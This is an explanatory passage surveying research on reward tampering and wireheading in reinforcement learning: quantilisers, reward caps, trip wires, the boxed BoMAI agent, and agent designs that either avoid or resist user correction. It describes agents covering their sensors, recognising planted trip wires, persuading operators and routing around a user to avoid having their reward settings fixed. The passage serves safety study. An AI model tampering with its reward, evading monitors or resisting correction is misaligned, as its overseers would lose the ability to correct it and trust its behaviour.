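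Cross-checking also fails if all the reports share the same error. If everyone in the house wrongly believes that robots should stand in the shower, asking more people will not help. The theorem applies better to faulty sensors than to mistaken judgements, since a sensor can be wrong in one place and accurate in another.

### Choosing at random among high rewards

Even without reports from elsewhere, the agent can avoid relying on a single state. Everitt and colleagues propose a simple quantiliser that visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

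Suppose k states are above the threshold. At most q of them are corrupt, so the agent's expected true reward per step is at least

δ · (1 − q/k)

A higher threshold raises the first factor but usually leaves fewer states to choose from, which lowers the second. If high rewards are as common as assumed above and any state could be corrupt, the best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and the average regret is at most

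1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for the Bayesian agents. It rises to 0.19 if 1% are corrupt and 0.53 if 10% are.

The quantiliser has to choose randomly among states rather than actions. Suppose one action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and 99 other actions all lead to the same corrupt state, which shows a reward of 1. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and occasionally takes a random one will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state. The quantiliser chooses each state half the time.

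In many tasks, an agent cannot stay in one state and keep earning reward. Everitt and colleagues extend the method to these tasks by choosing at random among policies that get their reward from different states. If the policies could share the same source of reward, the robot might be choosing among many routes to the same shower. The bound has the same form, but it can be very weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards, because δ must then be close to zero.

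### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested these ideas on a five-by-five grid. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the other tiles gave 0.1. They compared quantilisers with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of every action in every state. One version of Q-learning took a random action 10% of the time, and another, called softmax, chose actions with higher estimated values more often. The table gives average rewards over 100 runs of a million steps each.

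| Agent | Observed reward, 4 goals | True reward, 4 goals | True reward, 2 goals | True reward, 1 goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.657 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.035 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 | 0.594 | 0.378 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.666 | 0.621 | 0.133 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 | 0.504 | 0.049 |

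With four goal tiles, Q-learning and the quantilisers had almost the same observed reward, but Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Africa and Ting found a similar gap between reward and accuracy in language models trained on their own grades.

The quantilisers' results with four goals are about what one would expect. Five tiles are above the threshold, and four of them are goal tiles that earn about 0.9 at every step. The fifth is corrupt, and a quantiliser that picks it earns nothing for the rest of its life. The average is therefore 0.72, but no single run is close to it. A household with one robot would have a one-in-five chance of getting one that earns nothing.

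The results with one goal tile are harder to explain. Only the goal and the corrupt tile are above any of the three thresholds, so each quantiliser should choose the goal half the time and average 0.45. With δ at 0.8, the value the theorem recommends for one corrupt tile in 25, the average was only 0.049, which the agent's definition does not account for. The theorem's bound also does not apply to the grid, because high rewards are too rare.

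A maximin agent would behave much like the quantiliser if its uncertainty set contained possible true reward functions. Suppose it knows that at most one reading is false and plans for the worst true reward function that fits the readings. Whichever tile contributes most to its return may be worth nothing, so it does best by making the contributions equal. With four goal tiles, it spends about 20.4% of its time on each goal and 18.4% on the corrupt tile, ignoring travel. This guarantees a return of 0.735, slightly more than the 0.72 from choosing all five tiles equally often. Worst-case planning restrains the agent here because it gives the agent a reason not to rely on any single source of high reward.

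### Tape that stays on

Because tampering often lasts, the assumption that few states are corrupt is hard to satisfy. If the robot can tape over its sensor, the model needs two versions of every state, one with the tape on and one with it off, so half of all states are corrupt. The quantiliser's regret bound then rises to 0.91. A majority vote would need reports from more states than there are, though a report from a safe state would still work.

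Everitt and colleagues are more hopeful because they count policies instead of states. Disabling a sensor may take a long and very specific series of actions, so a quantiliser, which chooses at random among many successful policies, might rarely pick one that does it. They also consider a boat-racing game in which an agent scored about 20% more by circling a lagoon than by winning the race. A quantiliser would need to give up only about that much observed reward to have many race-winning policies to choose from.

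The model leaves out some kinds of tampering. It assumes the agent always knows which state it is in, which would not be true of an agent inside Ring and Orseau's delusion box. It also assumes a finite number of states and a corruption function that never changes. Everitt and colleagues list all of these as open questions.

### Later work

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that similar states have similar true rewards. The designers supply a distance between states, and the true rewards of two states can differ by at most that distance. Corrupt states stand out because they break this rule more often, or by more, than sound states do. The algorithm starts with the worst offender and marks states as corrupt until no violations remain. For each corrupt state, the agent then assumes the lowest true reward that the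 sound states allow:

lowest reward of x = max over sound states y of [ R(y) − distance(x, y) ]

This is worst-case planning over true reward. Mancuso and colleagues prove that the agent's policy will be optimal if some optimal policy avoids all corrupt states.

In the test grid, rewards fell from 10 at the goal to 6 at the far edges, but two corner tiles with a true reward of 6 showed 11. An ordinary agent went to a corner and got an observed return of 73 but a true return of 48. The agent with the new method got a true return of 64, as high as that of an agent trained on the true reward, but took 1.8 times as many episodes to learn. The new method's agent also reached the same return in a second grid where the best route crossed corrupt tiles, a case the theorem does not cover.

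Tape defeats this method too. The cleaning robot has three dirty states with the tape on, which show a reward of 1, and three with it off, which show 0. Each state conflicts with all three in the other group, so the algorithm can detect the conflict but cannot tell which group is corrupt by counting violations.

Other researchers assume that corruption is random. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), an adversary can replace a reward with any number, but only on randomly chosen steps, which make up fewer than half of the total. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) also analyses Q-learning against an adversary that knows everything about the problem, and describes related work on attackers with a limited budget. Random corruption is much easier to deal with. If 20% of the readings in every room are false, the robot can take many readings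 and use the median. If all the readings in the shower are false and those elsewhere are correct, the median in the shower is wrong even if the overall share of false readings is lower. An agent that seeks high rewards would also keep returning to the shower.

In a monitored MDP, a separate process called the monitor either shows the agent its true reward or hides it. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls such a problem unsolvable if no policy is optimal for all the reward functions that fit what the agent can see, and hopeless if every policy is optimal for at least one of them. The hopeless case is much like the situation in the no-free-lunch theorem.

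*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a worst-case rule for unsolvable problems. In its example, going up leads to gold and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. After enough attempts to find out, the agent assumes the snake and goes up. An agent that assumes the worst too soon may never discover rewards that it could have observed with more effort, so the algorithm sets aside some episodes for seeking out unseen rewards. The paper proves that the algorithm comes close to the best worst-case policy after a limited number of steps, the first such result for these problems.

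This agent treats a reward it can never see as the lowest possible, so it would have no reason to cover its sensor. But Kazemipour and colleagues assume that the monitor never shows a false reward, which excludes the example of the robot's tape. The result would apply to a robot whose sensor went blank when covered, but not to one whose sensor then reported a clean floor.

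## How can the gain and the harm from tampering be bounded?

An agent that can falsify its reward may still have little to gain from doing so. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and honest work earns r per step. Perfect tampering then adds at most 1 − r per step. Over the agent's whole life, with each step weighted by γ times the one before, the gain is at most

(1 − r) · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = (1 − r)/(1 − γ)

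(The returns in earlier examples are totals like this one multiplied by 1 − γ.) When r is 0.9 and γ is 0.99, tampering can add at most 10, which is ten times the highest reward for a single step. If honest work earns 0.99 per step instead of 0.9, tampering can add at most 1.

A small gain is enough to make an optimal agent tamper if it is certain to succeed, but not if it might fail. Suppose reward is capped at 1 per step, and a failed attempt ends all reward because the designers switch the robot off. With discount factor γ, an attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth at most p/(1 − γ), while honest work that earns r per step is worth r/(1 − γ). Tampering is therefore better only if p is greater than r. When honest work earns 0.9 per step, the robot needs a better than 90% chance of success. If tampering could produce a reward of 1,000 per step, a 0.1% chance would be enough.

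A failed attempt may reduce the robot's reward by less than that. If the robot still receives f per step afterwards, tampering can increase its expected reward once p exceeds (r − f)/(1 − f). With r at 0.9 and f at 0.5, the threshold falls to 80%. If failure doesn't reduce the reward at all, any chance of success is enough to make tampering worthwhile.

### Caps, horizons and detection

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes capping the reward, among other remedies. This works best against rare actions with enormous rewards. In an earlier example, the agent tampered 99.5% of the time despite a KL penalty, because tampering had an observed reward of 20. Capping rewards at 1.1, the value of the better honest action, would have reduced tampering to about once in a million choices, hardly more often than under the reference policy.

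A cap can also make a weak penalty sufficient. When tape stayed on the sensor, the penalty for applying it averaged only 0.14 per step. With rewards capped at 1 and honest work earning 0.9, the tape adds at most 0.1 per step, which is less than the penalty, so it is not worth applying. A more farsighted agent would need a stronger penalty. With γ at 0.999, the same penalty averages only 0.014 per step, and would be enough only if honest work earned at least 0.986.

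A cap on reward doesn't deter tampering if the false reward is no higher than an honest one. *Concrete Problems* points out that a cap won't stop a robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. The paper adds that designers may need to cap the total reward instead of the reward per step. If the total cannot exceed 50 and honest work always reaches 50, tampering adds nothing. But if honest work has a 5% chance of earning nothing, reliable tampering still raises the expected total by 2.5.

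Designers could also raise the honest reward by giving the robot 0.9 per step for being switched on and multiplying its other rewards by 0.1. Honest work would then earn 0.99 instead of 0.9, and the largest possible gain from tampering would fall from 10 to 1. But the difference between good and bad work would shrink by the same factor, so a robot with reliable tape would still prefer the tape. Only risky tampering would become less attractive, since it would need a 99% chance of success to be worthwhile. The robot would also have a stronger reason to avoid being switched off for any other purpose.

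A short horizon limits how much preparation is worthwhile. Suppose an episode has H steps, without discounting, and the robot must spend k of them preparing, with no reward. Tampering then earns at most H − k and honest work earns r · H, so tampering pays only if

k < (1 − r) · H

With r at 0.9, a robot with 100 steps would prepare for at most 9 of them, and a robot with 10 steps would not prepare at all. A short horizon does not help if tampering needs no preparation. The language models that learned to inflate their own grades did so in episodes that were a single answer long. Short horizons also discourage useful work that is rewarded only after a long time. If the tape stays on after an episode ends, the next episode begins with a covered sensor, so the designers also have to reset the equipment.

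Detection raises the chance that tampering fails. *Concrete Problems* suggests trip wires, which are apparent vulnerabilities that the designers plant and monitor. Suppose the robot cannot tell trip wires from real flaws and loses all future reward if it touches one. If one in five apparent flaws is a trip wire, an attempt has at most an 80% chance of success, which is too low for a robot that can earn 0.9 of the maximum reward honestly. If it could earn only 0.5 honestly, at least half the flaws would have to be trip wires. *Concrete Problems* warns that a very capable agent might recognise the trip wires and do less obvious harm instead. Trip wires also would not deter an agent that does not calculate its chances, but the designers would at least find out about the tampering.

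### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a short horizon with physical confinement. Its idealised agent, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the agent's reward is 0 for the rest of the episode. The next episode starts only when an operator is back in the room with the door locked and chooses to begin.

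The agent maximises reward in the current episode only. It might persuade the operator to act in the outside world, but the episode would be over and its rewards fixed by the time the operator got there. The causal influence diagram for this arrangement has no path from the agent's actions through the outside world to the rewards it maximises.

However, the agent has to learn where its rewards come from, and its observations fit more than one answer, as in the magic box thought experiment. If it concluded that its reward was the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator typed, it might trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change the stored number. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring diagram does not by itself make an agent safe.

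Their solution is a prior that penalises memory used during an episode. A world model can use unlimited memory between episodes, but each memory cell it needs during an episode multiplies its prior probability by a factor below 1. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards must track those events during the episode, so it should need more cells. If the factor is 1/2 and the model needs 20 extra cells, its prior probability is about a million times lower than that of an otherwise similar model.

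Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the penalty becomes more severe, the probability that the agent eventually stops using such models for good tends to 1. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and that the computer has not been tampered with. The arrangement also requires a room that lets no information out while the door is closed. The most questionable assumption is that every sufficiently accurate model with the dangerous link needs more memory than the true one. The evidence supports a much weaker claim, that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better agents on a public leaderboard.

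It is also a serious limitation that the result holds only "eventually", because an agent with the wrong model could do irreversible damage first. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), makes only informal claims about the time before that. It argues that such a reliable outcome would not happen by accident, so the same pressures probably act throughout the agent's life. It also points out that the agent only needs to believe that its rewards stop when the door opens.

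Inside the room, the agent still has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because operators can learn from a faulty answer and be better informed in the next episode. They could then ask for the best argument against a new proposal. This view is reasonable as long as nobody takes drastic action based on the first answer.

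### Limiting how often an agent tampers

Limiting the gain from tampering does not limit the harm. A robot that disables the smoke alarm along with its dirt sensor may gain very little and still burn down the house. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisers as a way to limit expected harm without knowing what form it might take.

A quantiliser needs a reference distribution D over actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests weighting each action by how likely a person would be to take it. A q-quantiliser ranks the actions by proxy reward and picks at random, in proportion to D, from the top fraction q of the distribution. An action that lies entirely within this fraction has its probability divided by q. An action on the boundary gets whatever probability remains, which is no more than that, and the others get none. So for every action

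Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, such as the damage from tampering. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up gives

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

A q-quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour, so the limit is 10 times for a 10% quantiliser and 100 times for a 1% quantiliser.

If the reference policy tampers once in a million choices, a 1% quantiliser tampers at most once in ten thousand, however high the observed reward for tampering. In the example where tampering had an observed reward of 20, a 1% quantiliser would take the better honest action 99.99% of the time, for a true return of 1.10. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee this bound, because policies with the same KL divergence can tamper at very different rates. This quantiliser's divergence from the reference policy is at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, but another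 policy with a divergence of 4.6 nats could tamper 38% of the time.

Once in ten thousand is still too often for an agent that makes many choices. Over ten thousand independent choices at that rate, the probability of tampering at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

and a robot needs to tape over its sensor only once. The reference policy itself has a probability of about 1% over the same period. If the designers would accept no more than 1%, the bound would require q to be 1, and the agent would just imitate ordinary behaviour.

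### Why no other method has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that a quantiliser has the highest expected proxy reward of any strategy whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference cost for every possible cost function. If a strategy takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the reference distribution D does, it exceeds this limit when that action is the only costly one. So each action a can have a probability of at most D(a)/q. A quantiliser maximises expected proxy reward within this constraint by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as it allows.

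This makes the quantiliser a maximin policy for designers who know only that ordinary behaviour has an average hidden cost of at most k. Its guaranteed value is its expected proxy reward minus k/q. For example, suppose the proxy rewards of ordinary actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the top fraction q has an average of 1 − q/2. The guarantee is then

1 − q/2 − k/q

which is highest when q is √(2k). If k is 0.005, the best choice is a 10% quantiliser, with a guaranteed value of 0.90. A 1% quantiliser guarantees only 0.495, the same as imitation. If k is 0.5 or more, imitation is best.

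MIRI notes that an agent that looks for a good enough plan may decide to build another agent that maximises the proxy, since that would work very well. A quantiliser would rarely do this if people rarely do it. But the guarantee depends on how safe the reference distribution is, and if ordinary behaviour is already likely to be very harmful, a limit of 100 times the usual harm offers little protection.

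### When errors can go either way

So far, we have assumed that actions can be worse than they look but never better. Carey (2019) drops this assumption in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* He writes the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part, and assumes only that the hidden part averages at least −k over people's demonstrations of the task.

If the hidden part can be at most c, a quantiliser still has the best guarantee. But the guarantee drops by a further c · (1 − q)/q, because hidden benefits in ordinary behaviour can offset hidden harms in the average. In the example above, letting actions be up to 0.01 better than they look lowers the 10% quantiliser's guarantee from 0.90 to 0.81.

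If losses are bounded but hidden benefits are not, the adversary can put large hidden benefits on the actions outside the quantiliser's top fraction, which the quantiliser never takes. The average over the demonstrations then stays acceptable even though every action the quantiliser takes loses the maximum amount. A maximiser loses no more than that and has a higher proxy reward. Carey shows that the best guarantee in this case comes from either maximising the proxy or imitating the demonstrations, depending on how large the losses can be.

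If neither the gain nor the harm is bounded, only imitating the demonstrators has any guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. The adversary can make the first action very bad and the second very good while leaving the demonstrators' average unchanged.

The table applies these results to the same example, with k at 0.005.

| Possible errors | Imitation | 10% quantiliser | Maximiser |
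|---|---|---|---|
| Actions may be much worse than they look, never better | 0.495 | 0.90 | no guarantee |
| Actions may be worse by at most 0.3, or much better | 0.495 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Actions may be worse by at most 0.8, or much better | 0.495 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Actions may be much worse or much better | 0.495 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Tape on a sensor fits the first row because it makes a dirty floor look clean, whereas a smear on the lens makes a clean floor look dirty. Designers who want to rely on a quantiliser therefore have to rule out large errors like the smear in ordinary behaviour, even though such errors seem harmless.

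The overview *Quantilization* calls the quantiliser more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but Carey trained approximate versions on three simulated tasks. In the first, a car had to get out of a valley, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning. In the third, a pinball game, the designers wanted the agent to score highly without trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise the proxy gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilisers had higher true returns.

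A 1% quantiliser did much better than imitation on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theory gave them a guarantee. A shortage of data may have been part of the problem. Carey had 3,835 demonstrations of hopping but only 380 pinball games, and the top 1% of 380 is fewer than four. All three tasks also test gaming rather than tampering.

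### Choosing a whole policy at random

A quantiliser that chooses each action separately can do much more than 1/q times the usual harm if the harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose an agent names two numbers between 0 and 1 and is rewarded with their sum. A 12.5% quantiliser that chooses both together picks a random pair with a sum of at least 1.5. If it chooses each number separately, both are above 0.875. Ordinary behaviour produces such a pair once in 64 times, so if those pairs are the harmful ones, the expected harm is 64 times the usual amount instead of at most 8 times.

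In an example from Taylor, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the reference distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and runs the result as a program after a million trades. Each trade is at most twice as likely as under the reference distribution, but the full sequence could be a dangerous program that coin tosses would almost never produce.

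Choosing a whole policy at random from the top fraction and following it for life extends the 1/q limit to all harm over the agent's lifetime, including harm from combinations of actions, but it leaves little room for improvement. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a proxy reward spread evenly between 0 and 1. A 1% quantiliser that chooses each action separately averages 0.995. The top 1% of whole runs average only about 0.508, because high and low rewards nearly cancel out over so many choices. The limit also gives no protection against use of the tape, because the reference policy has a 1% chance of using it at some point, and 100 times that is 100%.

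In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy worked out a compromise for MDPs. She assumed that the hidden cost depends on the state and adds up over time in the same way as reward. Let η be the reference policy's average hidden cost. The guaranteed return of a policy π is then

J(π, R) − η · max over s of [ μ_π(s) / μ_ref(s) ]

where μ_π(s) and μ_ref(s) are the shares of time that π and the reference policy spend in state s. The adversary puts the entire hidden cost in the state that π visits most disproportionately. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty also compares occupancy measures, but Kosoy's depends only on the largest ratio.

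In the earlier example of tape that stays on, a policy that applies it at once keeps the sensor covered for 99% of its discounted time, about 10,000 times as much as the reference policy. The reference policy's observed reward is too high only while the tape is on, so η is about 0.0001. The taping policy's guaranteed return is therefore 0.99 − 0.0001 · 10,000, or about 0, which is its true return. An agent that maximised Kosoy's guarantee would not apply the tape.

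Kosoy proved that the best policy needs to depend only on the current state, though it may have to randomise, and that an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. But the agent has to know the MDP, and the designers have to know η, which is as hard to estimate from a sample of ordinary behaviour as Laidlaw and colleagues' r.

### Deferring to a mentor

A quantiliser takes over any bad habits in the reference behaviour and may make them more frequent. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which plans for the worst of its most probable models, can instead limit the chance that it will ever be the first to tamper. But such an agent avoids anything unfamiliar, so it would learn very little by itself. It learns by sometimes letting a mentor act. At each step it does the following:

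1. It calculates Y, the highest return it can guarantee across its most probable models.
2. It picks one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates the return X that the mentor would get.
3. It picks a random positive number Z, for example between 0 and 2.
4. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its maximin policy.

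If X is 0.8 and Y is 0.6, the agent asks the mentor with 10% probability. If the difference shrinks to 0.02, the probability falls to 1%. As the agent learns, the mentor has less to add, so the agent eventually almost never asks.

The guarantee against tampering depends on w, the initial probability of the model in which tampering ends all reward. w equals the probability of the true model multiplied by a factor that depends on the event in question. Designers can improve the guarantee by first letting the mentor choose all the actions for a while. Suppose the factor is 0.1 and this period raises the probability of the true model from 1% to 50%. Then w rises from 0.001 to 0.05, and a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.9995 instead of 0.99999.

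Unlike the quantiliser's limit for a single choice, this guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime. The designers do not have to define tampering or recognise it when it happens. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, if the agent's models can represent which actions the mentor would never take, the probability that the agent never takes any of them approaches 1 as β approaches 1.

A sufficiently pessimistic robot also avoids harmless actions that nobody has tried. If nobody has ever cleaned the attic, the robot has as much reason to stay out of it as to leave its sensor alone. It can outperform its mentor mainly by choosing better among familiar actions.

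Cohen and Hutter cannot say how long the agent takes to match its mentor's return. They also cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Raising β strengthens the guarantee, but it also makes the agent take the worst case over more models. This can only lower Y, so the agent asks for help more often and uses more of the mentor's time.

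## Which agent designs remove the incentive to tamper?

Caps, quantilisers and mentors reduce how much an agent gains from tampering or how often it tampers, but the agent's objective still rewards tampering. Other designs change the objective so that the agent gains nothing by tampering.

Proving that an agent has no incentive to tamper does not guarantee a minimum return. A robot that always receives a reward of 1 has no incentive to cover its sensor, but it also has no reason to sweep, and it may still break the sensor by accident. A maximin policy guarantees a minimum return, but the guarantee does not restrict how the agent earns it.

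These proofs also fail in different ways. A maximin guarantee weakens only slightly if the true reward lies just outside the uncertainty set. Proofs about incentives usually rely on a causal influence diagram, so they hold for any probabilities and rewards consistent with the diagram, however capable the agent becomes. But if the diagram omits a single arrow, the proof can be invalid.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

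An ordinary agent can gain by rewriting its reward function because the new function will score its later behaviour. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy for agents that can change their own code, which is to score every predicted future with the reward function in force now. If Θₜ is the function in force at step t, the agent at step k maximises

Σ R(sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(sₜ; Θₜ)

where the sums run over future steps.

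Everitt and colleagues (2021) apply this and other designs to their grid of rocks and diamonds. The settings at first count each of the two rocks as +1 and the diamond as −1. An ordinary agent would change the diamond setting. An agent that judges the future by its current settings has no reason to do so, because its calculation would still count a diamond as −1 after the change.

If the agent visited the user, the user would correct the settings, and the agent would then want the diamond in the goal area and the rocks out of it. Under the current settings, that outcome is worth −1 per step instead of 2. An agent that takes this into account walks around the user and gathers rocks, so it resists correction even though it doesn't tamper with its reward function.

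Another version of the agent plans as if its current settings would govern all its later choices, even when they won't. It expects a reward of 2 per step whether or not it meets the user, so it gains nothing from a detour. Its ordinary route passes the user, who corrects the settings, and the agent then gathers the diamond as intended. But it doesn't seek correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would go on collecting rocks.

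Everitt and colleagues use "time-inconsistency (TI) considering" for the agent that avoids the user and "TI-ignoring" for the agent that accepts correction. They suggest that some common learning algorithms may already be of one type or the other. SARSA may be TI-considering because it values an action according to what the agent will actually do next, while Q-learning may be TI-ignoring because it assumes that the best available action will follow. Designers who worry most about accidental changes to the reward function may prefer the TI-considering agent, which protects it. The TI-ignoring agent cannot prepare for updates, so it may push rocks into the goal area only to push them out again later.

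Both versions require that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the reward function, the agent may rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function is installed. The TI-considering agent also requires that the reward function carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might change its settings just to learn from the user's reaction.

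### Learning from feedback without steering it

An agent could instead treat the true reward function as a fixed unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. Such an agent gains nothing from feedback it knows it forged, because the forgery does not change what the user wants. Its only incentive to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. In the grid, it visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers the diamond, and it ignores any source it does not trust.

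The designers have to tell the agent how feedback relates to the true reward function, because the agent never sees the true reward and so cannot learn this relationship. If the designers assume that users mostly choose sensible actions, the agent will misread feedback from a user it has manipulated. It may also dismiss a valid correction as uninformative, or interrogate the user to find out more.

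Another design doesn't require specifying that relationship. The agent predicts which reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy, and then maximises that function. In the grid, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The user would then have set the agent to gather diamonds, so it gathers diamonds, and changing the real settings makes no difference. This design requires an accurate causal model of events that never happened and can take a lot of computation. The agent may also ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

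Designers can combine these ideas by having the agent learn its reward function but ignore the possibility that someone will change the learning process. The agent then prepares for several possible reward functions. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the learning process with a simple instruction to use the current reward function.

### Why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning can still wirehead

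The best-known form of direct learning is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot watches a person who knows the true reward function and infers that function from the person's actions. Some researchers expected CIRL to avoid wireheading because the robot uses its observations only as evidence about the reward function.

Everitt and colleagues (2017) argue that it does not. In the earlier example of a room the person hates, a CIRL robot misreads the person's actions and stays there for good. The robot comes across a place where the evidence is already corrupt and has no way to find out, so the error does not come from deliberate tampering.

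The example still holds if the robot enters the room only by chance, as long as it can then choose to stay. It also holds without a faulty sensor, because a person who acts irrationally in that room would mislead the robot in the same way.

Direct learning can remove the incentive to tamper and still leave an agent with almost the largest possible regret. Everitt and colleagues consider two other sources of evidence safer: stories, which can describe almost any situation, and occasional careful evaluations by a person. Both can give the robot information about places other than the one it is in, as their cross-checking theorem requires, whereas a person's actions mainly show how they compare the places they can reach. But even a robot that learns from stories might end up in a place where it receives only stories about its own greatness.

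### Tampering with the reward function's input

A correct and untouched reward function can still receive false information. In another version of the grid, the agent observes only four tiles, and its reward function uses only those observations. The agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It gets the highest observed reward by covering all four tiles of its view with fake diamonds and then looking at the goal area. Judging the future by the current reward function does not prevent this, because that function calculates reward from the altered view.

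One remedy is a reward function that takes the agent's entire history of actions and observations as input. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, the function could reward the agent only for following that policy. In the grid, that means going one step up, then right, and then stopping. This shows only that a suitable reward function exists. Everitt and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that using it would usually be pointless, since designers who knew the right actions could just program them.

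Hibbard's proposal, which applies the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world, is more practical. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens can still know where the real diamond is. It has a reason to keep track of the diamond, because it may later remove the picture and its model must predict what it will see then. If no future observation could distinguish a real diamond from a fake, the agent would have no reason to model the difference, and the reward function could not use it.

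The reward function also has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the floor is clean, and its model stores this as (0.9, 0.1). If further training reversed the order of the two numbers, the same reward function would start to reward dirt. An agent that foresees such changes may try to prevent updates to its model, just as the TI-considering agent avoids correction. A TI-ignoring version of the agent has no such incentive. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining it with a TI-ignoring approach to the reward function, which under their assumptions removes the incentive for both kinds of tampering. The combination does not prevent gaming, so a robot whose reward function overlooks the space under the rug will still hide dirt there.

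### Value reinforcement learning

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that uses the ordinary reward signal as evidence about an unknown utility function u, which assigns a true reward to each state. The agent assigns probability B(r | s) to observing reward r in state s, and probability C(r | s) to r being the true reward there, given its beliefs about u.

Treating reward as evidence about an unknown utility function does not by itself remove the incentive to tamper. Suppose a robot is 80% sure that its household values a clean floor at 1 and a dirty one at 0, and 20% sure that the values are reversed. Sweeping has an expected value of 0.8. If the robot instead tapes over its sensor, it will observe a reward of 1 in a dirty room. Only the utility function that assigns 1 to a dirty floor fits this observation, so the robot will become certain that the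 household wants dirt. It can predict this in advance, so it assigns taping an expected value of 1 and tapes over the sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove that an unconstrained agent of this kind always values actions exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learner does.

They therefore allow an action only if, for every state s it could lead to and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

With the tape on, the robot is certain it will observe a 1, but assigns a probability of only 0.2 to dirt being worth 1. These probabilities differ, so the constraint forbids the tape. The constraint allows sweeping, because the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 both to observing a 1 and to a clean floor being worth 1.

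Under the constraint, the robot cannot expect an action to shift its beliefs about u in a particular direction. To see why, take the average of its updated beliefs over the rewards it might observe:

Σ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σ C(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = C(u)

where the sums run over r, and the first step uses the constraint and Bayes' rule. The value of an action then depends only on the states it leads to and the agent's present beliefs about u, with no term for observed reward. The robot can still learn from the reward it actually gets. It just cannot plan to be convinced of something convenient.

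The designers do not have to list the forbidden actions or find out how the agent represents tape. But they need a C that agrees with B wherever the sensor works properly, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to construct one reliably. If C is wrong, the constraint may forbid harmless actions. Everitt and Hutter also assume that false rewards occur only when the agent deliberately causes them, which excludes the smear on the lens and the shower.

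Some tampering can pass the test too. If the robot thought clean and dirty floors equally likely to be worth 1, a fault that swapped 0s and 1s would leave the predicted rewards unchanged. The robot would gain nothing by causing the fault, but if it did cause it, it would learn the opposite of what the household wanted.

### Rewards the agent has to estimate

An agent does not have to receive its reward through a sensor at every step. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studies agents that can estimate their reward only by an experiment, which may be costly. In one example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can tell gold from silver by sight, but it does not know which metal is heavier until it weighs some balls.

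If no experiment can reveal anything about the reward, an agent cannot learn it. Suppose one of two actions always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to 0, but the agent's observations are the same whichever action is better. If both possibilities are equally likely, every policy earns an average of 1/2 per step, whereas an agent that knew the better action would earn 1. This loss occurs even though no mistake is irreversible.

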